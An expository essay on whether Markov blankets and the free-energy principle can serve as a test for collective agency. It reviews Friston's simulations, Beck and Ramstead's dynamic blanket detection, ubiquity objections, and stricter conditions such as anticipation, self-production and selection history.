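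The 256-second window was also a choice, and longer windows produce denser networks and thicker blankets. If two particles had a 1 per cent chance of interacting in any given second, independently of other seconds, a 256-second window would connect them with a probability of 92 per cent, and a ten-second window with a probability of 10 per cent.

In Friston's simulation, 82 particles were external, which leaves 38 for the blanket. The internal particles lay close together with the blanket around them, like the inside of a cell. But only nearby particles could influence each other, so a blanket calculated from those influences was very likely to surround the internal particles. Friston inferred the blanket from the influences without checking that the internal and external particles were conditionally independent given the blanket. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai later showed that inferring a blanket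 this way can fail.

He did check whether the inside carried information about the outside. He reduced the internal particles' electrochemical activity over the last 512 seconds to 32 patterns and looked for a linear relationship between these patterns and each external particle's movement. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which destroys any real relationship. Five external particles were more strongly related to the inside than any particle in the reversed data. The best-predicted particle was furthest from the inside, and the match was clearest for a sudden movement at around 300 seconds.

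Friston gives the probability of this result by chance as 0.00052, but that is the probability of six or more such particles, if each has a 1 in 82 chance. The probability of five or more is 0.0034, which is still small. Both figures depend on the external particles being independent of each other, but these particles constantly jostled their neighbours, so the evidence is weaker than either figure suggests. The patterns also covered internal activity from 16 seconds before each moment to 16 seconds after it, so they can show that inside and outside were related, but not that the inside anticipated anything. Friston compares the relationship to the synchronised pendulum clocks, and leaves open whether the inside was predicting external events or causing them.

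In a last set of simulations, Friston prevented the internal, sensory or active particles from influencing the electrochemical states of their neighbours. Each time, the structure fell apart within 512 seconds, while the undisturbed one held together. He takes this as evidence that the structure maintains itself. But attraction between particles depended on their states being in step, so the intervention probably weakened the force holding them together, as demagnetising some of the magnets in a clump would.

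Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, raises a more serious problem for a test. Because the method always takes the eight highest-scoring particles, it finds exactly one entity at every moment, whether or not the soup contains any. It also has no rule for deciding whether the entity at one moment is the same as the entity at the next. If connections weakened in one cluster and strengthened in another, the inside could jump across the soup, and the method would treat both clusters as the same entity. A researcher studying teams would want to distinguish a team that moved from one that dissolved while another formed.

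### Labels that change over time

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, present an algorithm that lets elements join and leave a boundary. It starts from measurements of many small elements over time, such as the particles in a soup. Each element has a hidden label, which can be external, blanket or internal, and can change from one moment to the next. The model also contains three small sets of summary variables, e, b and i, which describe the collective behaviour of the elements with each label. For a single object, leaving out constant terms, they change as follows:

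e(t+1) = M₁ e(t) + M₂ b(t) + noise

b(t+1) = M₃ e(t) + M₄ b(t) + M₅ i(t) + noise

i(t+1) = M₆ b(t) + M₇ i(t) + noise

The algorithm estimates the weights in the matrices M₁ to M₇. Since i doesn't appear in the equation for e, or e in the equation for i, inside and outside can affect each other only through the blanket. An element's measurements depend only on the summary variables for its current label. An element has to spend at least one time step in the blanket when moving between external and internal. Each label can have several "roles", so burnt and unburnt fuse, for example, can both be external despite behaving differently.

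The number of possible boundaries grows combinatorially with the number of elements, so Beck and Ramstead use an algorithm that starts with a guess and improves it instead of checking every candidate. It estimates the labels given the summary variables, then the summary variables given the labels, then the weights, and repeats. They ran it for 50 rounds from at least ten starting points and kept the solution with the highest evidence lower bound, a score that rises with fit to the data and falls with complexity. This score is the negative of variational free energy, so the algorithm chooses a boundary by minimising the free energy of the researcher's model of the whole system. A low value doesn't imply that the object inside the boundary is minimising anything.

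The algorithm was tested on four simulated systems, including Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row of hanging balls and the ball at the far end flies out. An earlier method with fixed boundaries found one object centred on the middle ball, whatever the balls were doing. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object, on whichever side they were, and the resting balls as the environment. Balls were part of the boundary only during the brief collisions, so most of the time it was empty. The next most common solution made the resting balls the boundary, with the object swinging on one side and the environment on the other. Both solutions are reasonable descriptions of the toy, but they define the object differently.

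Another system was a burning fuse, with measurements of fuel, oxygen supply and temperature at 200 points along its length. The algorithm labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary. The labels moved with the flame, and when one flame went out, the object disappeared. Some runs labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but these had lower scores. The summary variable for the inside followed the release of heat, while the variable for the environment reflected the flame's position. Beck and Ramstead explain that their equations are symmetric between inside and outside. The algorithm might therefore find a boundary between a firm and its customers without indicating which side is the agent.

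The remaining two systems show how loosely the label "object" applies to what the algorithm finds. In one, the only element was a point following the Lorenz equations, circling one of two loops and switching unpredictably between them. The algorithm labelled the point as object near one loop, environment near the other, and boundary in between. In the other, simulated particles organised themselves into something like a cell with a nucleus and a membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to eleven objects and the algorithm found five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. Several of these are the same structure at different stages. An algorithm that counts stages as separate objects could also count one team as two after the team changed its routine.

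Beck and Ramstead call the labels sensible, mostly because the labels match how people see these systems. That standard is reasonable for a desk toy, but few people have reliable intuitions about where the boundary lies in a network of traders. Prediction would be a better standard, but Beck and Ramstead say the current version of the algorithm "cannot be relied upon for prediction". Its equations are linear, so it treats any non-linear behaviour as noise. Changes of label also don't depend on the summary variables, so without new data the labels soon become equally likely. Beck and Ramstead plan to address both problems. Until then, the algorithm can propose a boundary for a group, but researchers need a different model to test whether the boundary helps predict what the group will do.

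### Flames, firms and what the analyst still chooses

Friston said in 2013 that a candle flame has no Markov blanket. Critics later argued that the theory doesn't apply to the most interesting things, such as flames and living organisms, because they constantly exchange matter with their surroundings. Beck and Ramstead reply that this objection assumes a boundary is always made of the same matter. In their mathematical treatment of a burning fuse, the boundary is whichever point currently separates burnt from unburnt material, and the temperature there must equal the ignition temperature. They add that the fixed definition wrongly counts any stretch of fuse as a thing and wrongly excludes the flame.

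The reply is convincing about movement and turnover, and it helps with groups. A firm can replace all its staff within a few years, so a boundary tied to particular people would eventually enclose only former employees. But letting boundaries move makes it harder to choose between them, because there are far more moving boundaries than fixed ones. Beck and Ramstead concede that this choice requires a principle beyond the free-energy principle. They use Occam's razor, by which the best boundary is the one that gives the simplest description of the whole system. They claim only that labeling the resulting objects is useful for prediction and compression, not that the objects have any metaphysical significance. A simple description is reasonable to want, but it is not obviously connected to agency.

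The analyst still chooses what to measure and how often, how many objects to allow, how many summary variables and roles each gets, and whether the equations are linear. These choices matter most when the data are weak. In *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, Possati (2026) deliberately influences the result of Beck and Ramstead's algorithm by adding functional requirements, so that it can help design products. Each requirement has a target, a tolerance and a weight, and solutions that miss the target by more than the tolerance lose points. With weak data, the requirements largely determined which kind of boundary the algorithm chose, and with completely uninformative data they would determine it entirely. This may suit a designer who needs a cup to hold water, but a researcher who expects a team to be an agent could likewise get a boundary around the team because of that expectation rather than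 the data.

The algorithm's equations also assume that inside and outside don't affect each other directly, so comparing solutions from different starting points only shows which boundary fits best. To test whether there is a boundary at all, the researcher would have to fit a rival model that allows direct effects and see whether it describes the data better.

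## Checking whether the boundary singles out agents

Suppose a researcher has found a boundary around a group, and a rival model with direct effects between inside and outside fits the data worse. The group then has a Markov blanket, but this is evidence of agency only if things that aren't agents usually lack one. If stones, flames and arbitrary parts of a crowd also have blankets, finding one doesn't help show that the group is an agent.

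Proponents of the free-energy principle accept that blankets are common. Ramstead and colleagues wrote in 2023 that "essentially all physical systems feature Markov blankets", and they apply the principle even to stones, at least over some timescales. The few exceptions are things with no structure or no environment, and any part of a gas in which everything affects everything else over the period of interest. On this account, a blanket distinguishes a thing from its background but does not single out agents, because most things are not agents.

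### Why large systems almost always have a blanket

Critics had shown that separation does not guarantee conditional independence, especially in small systems. For large systems, Ramstead and colleagues rely on a result from Sakthivadivel's *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems* (2022). It addresses the sparse coupling conjecture, which states that in a large enough system, parts that do not influence each other directly are independent given whatever lies between them.

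The result builds on the condition that Heins and Da Costa derived for systems with a Gaussian steady state. Take an external variable i and an internal variable j that do not directly influence each other. Let Q be the matrix of circulation and P the inverse covariance matrix. Sakthivadivel defines the blanket index of the pair as

index_ij = sum over all other variables t of (Q_it × P_tj)

If the dynamics are linear and separate noise of strength Γ_ii acts on variable i, the steady-state equation gives

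P_ij = −index_ij / Γ_ii

A zero in P means conditional independence, so the index measures how much the inside and outside still depend on each other given the boundary. Suppose that only one term in the sum is non-zero, with Q_it = 0.2 and P_tj = −0.3, that Γ_ii is 1, and that the diagonal entries of P are 2. The index is then −0.06, and the partial correlation between inside and outside is −0.03. Detecting a correlation that small would usually take almost nine thousand independent observations.

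A strict blanket needs an index of zero for every pair of internal and external variables. Sakthivadivel thinks this is too demanding for anything that exchanges material with its surroundings, and defines a weak blanket, for which the indices only have to be small overall. Most pairs are then independent, but some may not be. The condition also has to hold only for the variables someone wants to measure, and only on some timescale, because fast exchanges average out over longer periods. Sakthivadivel argues that among large systems with a steady state, several timescales and sparse circulation, those without a weak blanket form a set of measure zero, so a system picked at random from this group would almost certainly have a weak blanket.

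This guarantee is weaker for groups than it sounds, because nobody picks organisations at random. Cases with measure zero can still be common in practice, just as people constantly use whole numbers even though these have measure zero among the real numbers. A manager can, for example, set up a team in which everyone hears everything. Sakthivadivel mentions a similar exception, in which parts that mix strongly and are correlated over long distances have extremely weak blankets of their own and together form a cohesive whole at a larger scale.

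Size also helps less when the network isn't sparse. The proof uses a normalised index, which is the index divided by its largest possible value. If every entry in the two matrices is −1, 0 or 1 at random, the index is typically about 7 out of a possible 100 when the sum has 100 terms, and about 67 out of 10,000 when it has 10,000. The normalised index falls by a factor of ten, but the index itself rises by the same factor, and the leak depends on the index itself. A large, dense network could therefore have a low normalised index and still have a leaky boundary.

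Ramstead and colleagues point out that the index can measure how far a system departs from a strict blanket. A graded score might be more useful than a yes or no for testing groups, but nobody has proposed how low a score must be to indicate agency, and a stone could easily score lower than a committee.

Sakthivadivel also sketches a shorter argument that blankets are ubiquitous. If nothing kept two coupled systems apart, they would mix until their statistics were identical, and then they would be one system. So any two distinct systems have a blanket between them. If that is right, having a blanket means little more than being distinguishable from one's surroundings. Beck and Ramstead likewise write that a blanket "merely indicates a possible partitioning" of a system into two interacting parts.

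### Twelve agents in a ring

Even a small network can have many blankets. Suppose twelve agents form a ring and each influences only its two neighbours, with equal strength in both directions and equal noise. Conditional independence then follows the pattern of influence exactly, as in the symmetric networks that Aguilera and colleagues studied.

Take any run of consecutive agents. The two agents beside it screen it off from the others, provided that at least one agent is left over. A run can therefore have between one and nine members, and it can start at any of twelve places, which gives

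12 × 9 = 108 candidate agents

A run of k agents leaves 10 − k agents outside, which form another run with the same two boundary agents. The 108 candidates therefore form 54 pairs, in which each run is the other's outside. Counting the boundaries also gives 54, because 12 of the 66 possible pairs of agents are neighbours and each remaining pair divides the ring in two.

The rule that Friston used in his 2013 simulation also puts the other parents of a variable's children in the blanket. Each run in the ring then needs two boundary agents on each side instead of one, which still leaves 84 candidates. The number is far higher if a candidate doesn't have to be a single run. Under the original rule, any set of agents has a blanket and an outside as long as at least one agent is neither in the set nor next to a member of it. Of the 4,095 possible sets, 2,596 (63 per cent) meet this condition.

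These figures would be the same whether the agents were traders, thermostats or people passing on rumours. The blankets exist because most pairs of agents have no direct link. If all twelve influenced each other directly, no set would have a blanket, even if four of them were carrying out a joint plan. So the test accepts arbitrary groups in a sparse network and rejects well-coordinated ones in a dense network, which is roughly the opposite of what a test for collective agency should do.

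A single probability distribution over the twelve agents implies all 54 boundaries, so any evidence for that distribution supports them all equally. More data would therefore not narrow down the candidates, and a researcher who prefers one boundary needs another reason for choosing it.

### Which side is the agent

The definition of a Markov blanket treats both sides alike, because if the inside is independent of the outside given the boundary, the outside is also independent of the inside. When the two sides are exchanged, the two parts of the boundary swap roles, so the states through which a group acts on its surroundings become the states through which the surroundings sense the group. Ramstead and colleagues use this symmetry to describe a system from an observer's point of view, exchanging its internal and external states.

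Beck and Ramstead show that a researcher can use the statistics of a boundary to calculate the agent's policy, or how likely each action is given what the agent has sensed so far. But the same statistics also give the probability of each sensory input given the agent's past actions, which they call the "policy" of the external system.

A firm can therefore pass the test only if the rest of the economy passes it too. One could also credit the rest of the economy with preferences, since it occupies some states often. Few people would want to say that everything except one firm is an agent, so a test with that implication leaves out something important. Choosing the smaller side wouldn't solve the problem in general, because the two sides can be the same size. In the ring, for example, a run of five has another run of five outside it.

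The boundary also reveals little about what is inside it. Beck and Ramstead classify objects by the statistics of their boundaries, so two objects belong to the same type if one could replace the other without changing how the boundary behaves. A committee of nine and a single official who always reached the same decisions would belong to the same type. That is reasonable if agency is a matter of behaviour, and it lets a group qualify as an agent without having anything like a brain. But it also means we can't tell from a committee's blanket whether the members decide jointly or the chair decides alone. Beck and Ramstead add that these types are specific to an environment. A team that moved to a new client could therefore change type without changing how it works, because the statistics of its boundary partly reflect the client.

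### From Pearl blankets to Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues offer an explanation for why people took blankets to identify agents even though blankets are so common. They distinguish Pearl blankets, which are modelling tools, from Friston blankets, which are supposed to be real boundaries. They compare Pearl blankets to the contour lines on a map, which help people read the map but aren't on the land itself. Friston blankets are more like the mountains and rivers that the map represents.

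According to Bruineberg and colleagues, the two kinds of blanket belong to different research programmes. In "inference with a model", a scientist or an organism uses a model to infer something unobserved, and a blanket identifies the variables that matter for the calculation. In "inference within a model", a scientist represents an organism and its environment as one network and tries to find the organism's boundary in it, so only this programme could reveal where an agent ends.

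"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" uses the knee-jerk reflex to show that a person's Markov blanket can include objects outside the body. The spinal neurons that make the leg kick can be activated by a motor command from the patient's brain or by a tap from a doctor's hammer. If the motor command is the internal state, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is the child's other parent. The hammer therefore belongs to the patient's Markov blanket, and Friston's scheme classifies it as a sensory state. Treating the spinal neurons as internal doesn't solve this, because the leg's movement then becomes part of the blanket, along with anything else that could move the leg, such as a kick from a bystander.

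Groups would have the same problem. Suppose a committee advises a minister, and a lobbyist who has never met the committee also influences the minister's decision. The lobbyist is another parent of that decision and so belongs to the committee's blanket. It is correct to include the lobbyist when predicting what the committee did, because someone who knows both the decision and how hard the lobbyist pushed can infer more about the committee's advice. But the lobbyist is neither a member of the committee nor one of its points of contact, so the blanket is wrong as an account of who is.

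Bruineberg and colleagues consider three views of how a blanket in a model relates to a boundary in the world. The first is that the world literally is a network of probabilistic variables, with blankets nested inside blankets. Blankets would then be real boundaries, but this is a large metaphysical assumption that the mathematics alone does not support. A less extreme view is that blankets accurately represent real boundaries. Different models of a system have different blankets, so a researcher would need a principled reason to prefer one model. Bruineberg and colleagues suspect that anyone who had such a reason would have little further use for the blanket. The third view treats the whole model as a useful device. It requires the fewest assumptions, but a researcher who adopts it can no longer claim to have discovered a boundary.

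Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that there is only one kind of Markov blanket, which appears in different mathematical contexts. He compares this to numbers: there are no natural numbers between 1 and 2 but infinitely many real numbers, and 1 is the same object either way. This is a fair point about the definition, but the analogy supports Bruineberg and colleagues at least as much. If an object's properties can change with its context, then success in one context doesn't guarantee success in another, and they criticized the literature for assuming that it does.

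The commentary *There is no "inference within a model"* argues that even the cautious option fails because it is circular. The rule for finding a Pearl blanket starts from a target variable, so anyone using it to find a system's boundary must already know which variables make up the system. This matters in the ring, where each of the 54 boundaries is correct for some choice of target. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm avoids this circularity in one sense, because it estimates the inside and the boundary together. But it chooses between partitions by Occam's razor, so the choice of target depends on simplicity rather than on the blanket.

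### A steam engine that infers

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that too many things would still pass the test even if it drew on the rest of the theory and counted only blankets whose insides minimise free energy. Their best example is the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine running at a constant speed.

*Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes how the governor works. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two metal balls attached. As the spindle speeds up, the balls swing outwards and, through a linkage, partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows too much, the balls drop and the valve opens again. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous in 1995 as an example of a system that regulates something without representing it. A computer doing the same job would measure the speed and then work out what to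 do, whereas the governor has only parts that push on each other.

Yet Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg showed in 2020 that an engine coupled to a governor can be analysed as performing active inference. A simplified version shows why this isn't difficult. Suppose that the governor "expects" a speed of v*, and that its expectation is a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. The surprise of an actual speed v is then

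(v − v*)² / 2σ² + constant

If the expected speed is 60 revolutions a minute and σ is 2, the surprise at a speed of 64 is 2 above the minimum. Closing the valve until the speed drops to 62 reduces this excess to 0.5. Any device that pushes a quantity back towards a fixed value, such as a thermostat or the float in a cistern, reduces surprise in this sense, because the modeller can always centre the expectation on that value.

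Baltieri and colleagues asked what anyone gains by describing a governor in terms of perception and action. They did not conclude that governors have minds. Bruineberg and colleagues cite work by others that applies the same framework to the Earth's climate and to enzyme reactions. If all these things count as very simple agents, people would not learn what they want to know about a network of AI systems by calling it an agent.

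The governor also fails the condition Jørgensen and colleagues proposed for non-trivial agency. Its rule for turning speed into a valve position depends on the shape of the linkage and stays the same whatever engine it is attached to. If someone rebuilt the engine so that closing the valve made it run faster, the governor would still close the valve as the engine sped up.

### The Markov blanket trick

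Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Markov Blanket Trick* that the free-energy principle is not the universal principle its proponents take it to be. They say it merely uses Markov blankets to extend Bayesian inference to every domain, which is the "trick" of the title. If so, the principle does not apply to systems without a blanket, and they say some interesting systems have none. They also argue that active inference presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them. This objection applies to groups, because a researcher who labels some of a committee's records "sensory" and others "active" has assumed that the committee senses and acts before testing whether it does.

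Ramstead replied in *One person's modus ponens* (2022). The title alludes to the saying that one person's modus ponens is another's modus tollens. Two people can agree that A implies B, but one accepts A and concludes B, while the other rejects B and concludes that A is false. Raja and colleagues argue that if the principle were universal, everything would have a blanket, but some things don't, so the principle isn't universal. Ramstead grants that their argument is valid but rejects the premise that some systems lack blankets, citing work on how common blankets are. Candle flames are one of the disputed cases.

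The reply may well succeed as a defence of the principle, but it makes the ubiquity objection stronger. Flames were the best-known example of a system without a blanket until Beck and Ramstead found moving boundaries around them. In the discussion under *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suggests that if an agent's boundary seems to move, it may be possible to define new variables that follow it, so that an ordinary fixed blanket exists among those variables. This would make it even harder to rule systems out, because a researcher with that much freedom could probably find a blanket around almost anything.

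If Raja and colleagues were right, that wouldn't necessarily help a test for agents. Such a test requires that non-agents lack blankets, but the disputed cases include living organisms, and a test that excluded organisms would be worse than one that excluded nothing. Proponents have good reason to extend the definition to cover organisms, but their extensions also cover flames.

### If blankets were never supposed to identify agents

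Ramstead and colleagues answer the ubiquity objection by saying that the principle was never meant to identify agents. In their view, it offers no useful account of what separates living from non-living systems, or conscious from non-conscious ones, and it is vacuous because it is so general. Their answer rules out using a blanket alone as a test. It is also hard to reconcile with the earlier suggestion by Kirchhoff and colleagues that any system with a blanket can be thought of as at least a rudimentary agent.

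Ramstead and colleagues also defend this generality as a virtue. In their view, insisting on a principled line between cognitive systems and others amounts to believing in élan vital, a special force that some thinkers once attributed to living things. But drawing such a line doesn't require believing in a special force. Clocks obey the same physics as stones, and people can tell which objects keep time without believing in a special timekeeping force. A test for collective agency could likewise pick out a pattern of organisation that some groups have and others lack. The next step would be to add conditions that describe such a pattern.

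Ramstead's reply to Bruineberg and colleagues is more helpful to someone designing a test. He treats scientific models as useful fictions, and says that researchers can compare models of a boundary by their evidence, which is the probability that a model gives to the data after averaging over its possible parameter values. A comparison of this kind can exclude groups, and it can run on records of what they did. Suppose that a model of separate members gives a group's actual decisions a typical probability of 0.60 each, while a model of the group as a single agent gives them 0.65. Over a hundred decisions, the ratio in favour of the single agent is

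(0.65 / 0.60)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3,000

That would be strong evidence, provided the researcher had not fitted the models to the same decisions. But it would support the assumption that the group acts as one, which goes beyond saying that the group has a boundary. If a free-energy description of the Watt governor predicts the same speeds as an engineer's equations, the two fit the data equally well. The 54 boundaries in the ring all follow from the same model, so the same evidence supports all of them until someone adds an assumption about what one of the groups will do.

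Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, think that Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish too sharply between blankets as modelling tools and blankets as real boundaries. Scientists can start with a blanket as a convenience and gradually add features of the system, such as how a cell rebuilds its membrane. As the model's causal claims become more specific, treating the boundary as real becomes more reasonable. Seth and colleagues deny that these additions make the blanket redundant, because it still specifies the part of the model that concerns the boundary.

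This seems right about how science usually works, and it gives the blanket a modest role in testing groups. The ubiquity objection still stands, because a stone and a cell could start from the same kind of blanket, and only the additions would distinguish them. But Seth and colleagues propose a way to judge the additions. They distinguish between being a model and having one. The Watt governor is a model of its engine, in the sense that an outside observer can read the engine's speed from the position of the governor's balls, but it doesn't have a model that it uses to draw conclusions. They allow that the difference is one of degree, and hold that a researcher may say a system has a model if doing so leads to new, testable predictions that nobody would have made otherwise.

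A purchasing team, for example, might be a model of its supplier only in the sense that its orders rise and fall with deliveries. If it also has a model of the supplier, it should order early when it hears of a strike that has not yet delayed anything. A team that reorders only when the shelves are nearly empty, however reliably, is reacting to its stock level as the float in a cistern reacts to the water level.

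## Stricter conditions that could separate agents from other bounded systems

Kirchhoff and colleagues answer the objection that too many things have blankets by distinguishing systems that can act in anticipation, such as a purchasing team that orders early because of a strike, from those that can't, such as a pendulum. Three other proposals would require, respectively, that a system infer its own actions, produce itself, or have a history of selection. A fifth treats having a blanket as a matter of degree instead of adding a condition.

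### Acting on expected outcomes

Kirchhoff and colleagues describe their pendulum clocks as engaging in "mere active inference", in which each clock's next movement depends only on the present state of the pendulum and the beam. "Adaptive active inference" requires a generative model with temporal depth, which represents how future observations depend on what the system does now. The system uses this model to compare courses of action and takes the one with the lowest expected free energy. In their thought experiment, a clock would qualify if it could jump between beams and looked for beams whose tiny movements revealed another pendulum.

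As an example of a system that passes, Kirchhoff and colleagues describe an animal that can't swim and keeps away from riverbanks. It has never drowned, so it must be acting on an expectation. They trace this expectation to natural selection, since earlier animals jumped in and died. But an inherited aversion to riverbanks would keep the animal just as safe even if it never compared possible futures, so its caution alone does not show that it passes. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change what an action will lead to while keeping the present situation the same.

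Suppose a purchasing team prefers having the right amount of stock next month to having the wrong amount, by 0.9 to 0.1, and that neither of its options would teach it anything. The table gives each option's chance of leading to the right amount, followed by its expected free energy.

| | No strike coming | Strike coming |
|---|---|---|
| **Order early** | 0.5; 1.204 | 0.9; 0.325 |
| **Wait** | 0.9; 0.325 | 0.3; 1.643 |

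The current stock level is the same in both cases, so a team that responds only to stock acts the same way in each. A team that minimises expected free energy waits in the first case and orders early in the second. A simple rule of ordering early after any news of a strike would produce the same pattern, so the researcher should also test how the team responds to news of a strike at a supplier it can easily replace.

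The result can also depend on when the test is applied. Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest that the ultimate aim of adaptive active inference is a world so predictable that mere active inference is enough. Their example is the sea squirt, which digests its own brain once it has attached to a suitable spot. A firm with guaranteed supplies and loyal customers may likewise show no foresight for years, and an observer could not tell from records of those years whether it was capable of any.

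### Inferring one's own actions

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) divides things with Markov blankets into several kinds of "particle", a term it uses for things of any size. Inert particles have no active states, and active particles have some. Conservative particles are active particles with almost no noise in their own states, so they follow their most likely path. Strange particles are conservative particles whose active states don't directly affect their internal states. In the earlier notation, the flow of their internal states is f(s, i) instead of f(s, a, i).

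The inside of a strange particle can find out what the particle has done only through its senses. Its beliefs therefore have to cover its own actions as well as the outside world:

q(e, a | i) = p(e, a | s)

For conservative particles, Friston and colleagues derive that the surprise of a course of action equals its expected free energy. A strange particle then looks as if it expects to take actions with low expected free energy and acts to fulfil that expectation, which looks like planning to an observer. In their account, a fish that seems to be searching for food merely believes that the water carries it along in a way that brings food to its mouth.

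A simulated agent illustrates this information-seeking behaviour. It sees only part of a picture of a face at a time and moves its gaze eight times, each time to where it expects to learn most about whether the face is upright, inverted or rotated. However, the programmers had the agent calculate expected free energy explicitly, so the simulation doesn't show that hiding a system's actions from its inside is enough to produce this behaviour.

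A thermostat casts doubt on that. Its sensor detects what the heater is doing only through the temperature of the room, so it has the required causal structure, and it could pass if its noise is negligible and its internal states encode the right beliefs. A lift controller that receives signals directly from its own motor fails, however well it schedules its journeys. Friston and colleagues credit thermostats with a weak kind of sentience. They also admit to being "deliberately vague" about how far ahead a particle looks, so a strange particle may be almost entirely reflexive. Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues (2024), in *From Physics to Sentience*, object that the classification conflates autonomy and agency, because being driven by meaningful internal dynamics is different from planning towards explicitly represented goals.

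The requirement of low noise is easier for groups to meet. If 400 birds each misjudge their heading by about 20 degrees, independently, their average heading is off by only about 1 degree. A real flock would average out less of the error, because birds that copy their neighbours also copy their errors. But low noise is weak evidence of agency. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) distinguishes people from small particles in a heat bath by describing people as "precise agents". Agents that follow classical mechanics are always precise in this sense, so the condition does not distinguish a person from a planet.

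To check for hidden actions in a group, a researcher could fit models with and without a direct link from the group's actions to its insiders and compare them, as Friston and colleagues suggest for particles in general. It would be more convincing to run an experiment, such as secretly cancelling one of the purchasing team's orders and seeing whether the team's plans change before the delivery fails to arrive. If they do, the team's actions affect its insiders directly, so the team is not strange.

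*Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) explains that a strange particle cannot infer that it is the one acting, because it has no beliefs about how its internal states relate to its actions. The paper describes a stricter kind of particle, whose higher-level internal states hold beliefs about the lower-level ones. It proposes measuring this particle's sense of agency by the mutual information, under those beliefs, between the lower-level internal states and the actions. For example, if a firm's head office makes one of two equally likely decisions and believes that its branches carry out the decision nine times in ten, the measure is 0.368 nats. If the head office believes that the branches ignore its decisions, the measure is zero. This measure suits a firm better than plain strangeness does, because a firm that keeps track of its own decisions can score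 highly.

### Self-production and precariousness

Neither condition requires a system to make or maintain its own boundary. The theory of autopoiesis, developed by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, does require this. *Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) divides the requirement into two parts. The processes in a network must regenerate the relations between them, and by doing so the network must distinguish itself from its surroundings. The enactive approach, which developed partly from this theory, adds that agents are precarious, meaning that their processes would run down if the rest of the network stopped sustaining them. A cell meets all these conditions because its metabolism produces its membrane, the membrane keeps the chemicals of metabolism together, and neither lasts long without the other. A pebble does not meet them, since it lasts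 for thousands of years without rebuilding anything.

Di Paolo and colleagues accuse proponents of the free-energy principle of confusing this process with a Markov blanket. A blanket is a statistical pattern that can exist regardless of who or what maintains it. A commentary published with Bruineberg and colleagues' article similarly objects that Friston's account treats the blanket as a precondition of active inference, although living things also produce their boundaries by acting.

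Di Paolo and colleagues also object to the steady state. A developing organism can change which variables matter and which laws govern it, whereas a steady-state density stays the same. Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, describe a steady state as an approximation over a specified period, such as a 24-hour cycle. This approximation does not work well for a tadpole that becomes a frog, or for a firm that starts out making paper and ends up making telephones. The version based on paths only partly helps, because Friston and colleagues still assume that the rules of change stay fixed over "some relevant time interval" without specifying which, as Sheikhbahaee and colleagues point out.

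Nave's *A Drive to Survive* (2025) takes this criticism furthest. Nave argues that the free energy principle reduces survival to repeating the same "most likely" pattern of activity, whereas organisms are inherently unstable and stay alive by constantly rebuilding themselves. Nave favours constraint closure, in which the parts that channel a system's processes, such as a cell membrane, depend on one another for their upkeep.

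*A Matter of Time* treats self-production as only part of agency. A system is autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints while matter flows through it, and goal-directed if it tends to keep itself viable. It is an agent if it also adjusts how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of possible futures, a condition close to that of Kirchhoff and colleagues. The paper compares a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell, all of which can show stable or recurrent behaviour. The cell differs from the thermostat because the standard for its behaviour comes from the conditions of its own survival rather than from a target set by a user.

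The paper's emphasis on timescales suggests listing whatever holds a group together, such as staff, skills, contracts and routines, and finding out how quickly each decays and who renews it. If a quarter of a firm's remaining staff leave every year and nobody replaces them, half are gone in about two and a half years. A firm that lasts for decades must therefore be renewing its workforce, or someone else must be doing it for the firm.

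Requiring a system to produce itself rules out pebbles, but it may also rule out groups that people have good reason to call agents. A jury does not produce itself, because a court assembles it, gives it its rules and dissolves it after the verdict. It can still weigh evidence and reach a decision as a group. For anyone mainly concerned with what a group will do, self-production looks more like evidence that the group will last than a requirement for agency.

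### A history of selection

In *Life, mind, agency*, another commentary on the article by Bruineberg and colleagues, Veit and Browning (2022) argue that Markov blankets don't identify the boundaries that matter for evolution. In their view, finding those boundaries requires asking what an organism is for, and the free-energy principle would need to explain how minimising free energy helps the organism survive and reproduce. Friston and two colleagues wrote in 2012 that fitness and negative free energy are the same thing. Veit and Browning see no reason to believe this. They point out that an animal could avoid most prediction errors by sitting still in a dark room, but animals did not evolve to do so (the "dark room problem").

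The usual reply to the dark room problem is that an animal whose model leads it to expect food and company would find a dark room very surprising. This explains why the animal avoids dark rooms, but not why it has those expectations instead of ones that a dark room would satisfy. The obvious explanation is that animals with the latter expectations left fewer offspring, which supports Veit and Browning's view that selection is an essential part of the account.

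To meet this condition, a group would need to have its present organisation because similar organisation helped earlier groups survive and multiply. A honeybee colony plausibly meets it, because colonies produce new colonies that inherit their traits. A hurricane does not, because it leaves no offspring that resemble it.

Testing this requires records of many groups over several generations, and evidence that new groups resemble the ones they came from. Suppose half the firms in an industry share a practice and start an average of 1.2 new firms each, while the others start 0.8. If new firms copy their parents exactly, 60 per cent of the new firms have the practice. If they choose their practices at random, the figure stays at 50 per cent and the difference in success has no lasting effect.

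The condition explains why a group has its goals, but it is a poor guide to what a new group can do. A network of AI agents set up yesterday would fail the condition even if the network planned and acted as a unit.

### Degrees of separation

Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system has a blanket with a score:

density = 1 − I(inside; outside | blanket) / I(inside; outside)

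Here I is mutual information, the amount you can learn about one thing from another. The score is 1 if the blanket accounts for all the mutual information between inside and outside, and 0 if it accounts for none.

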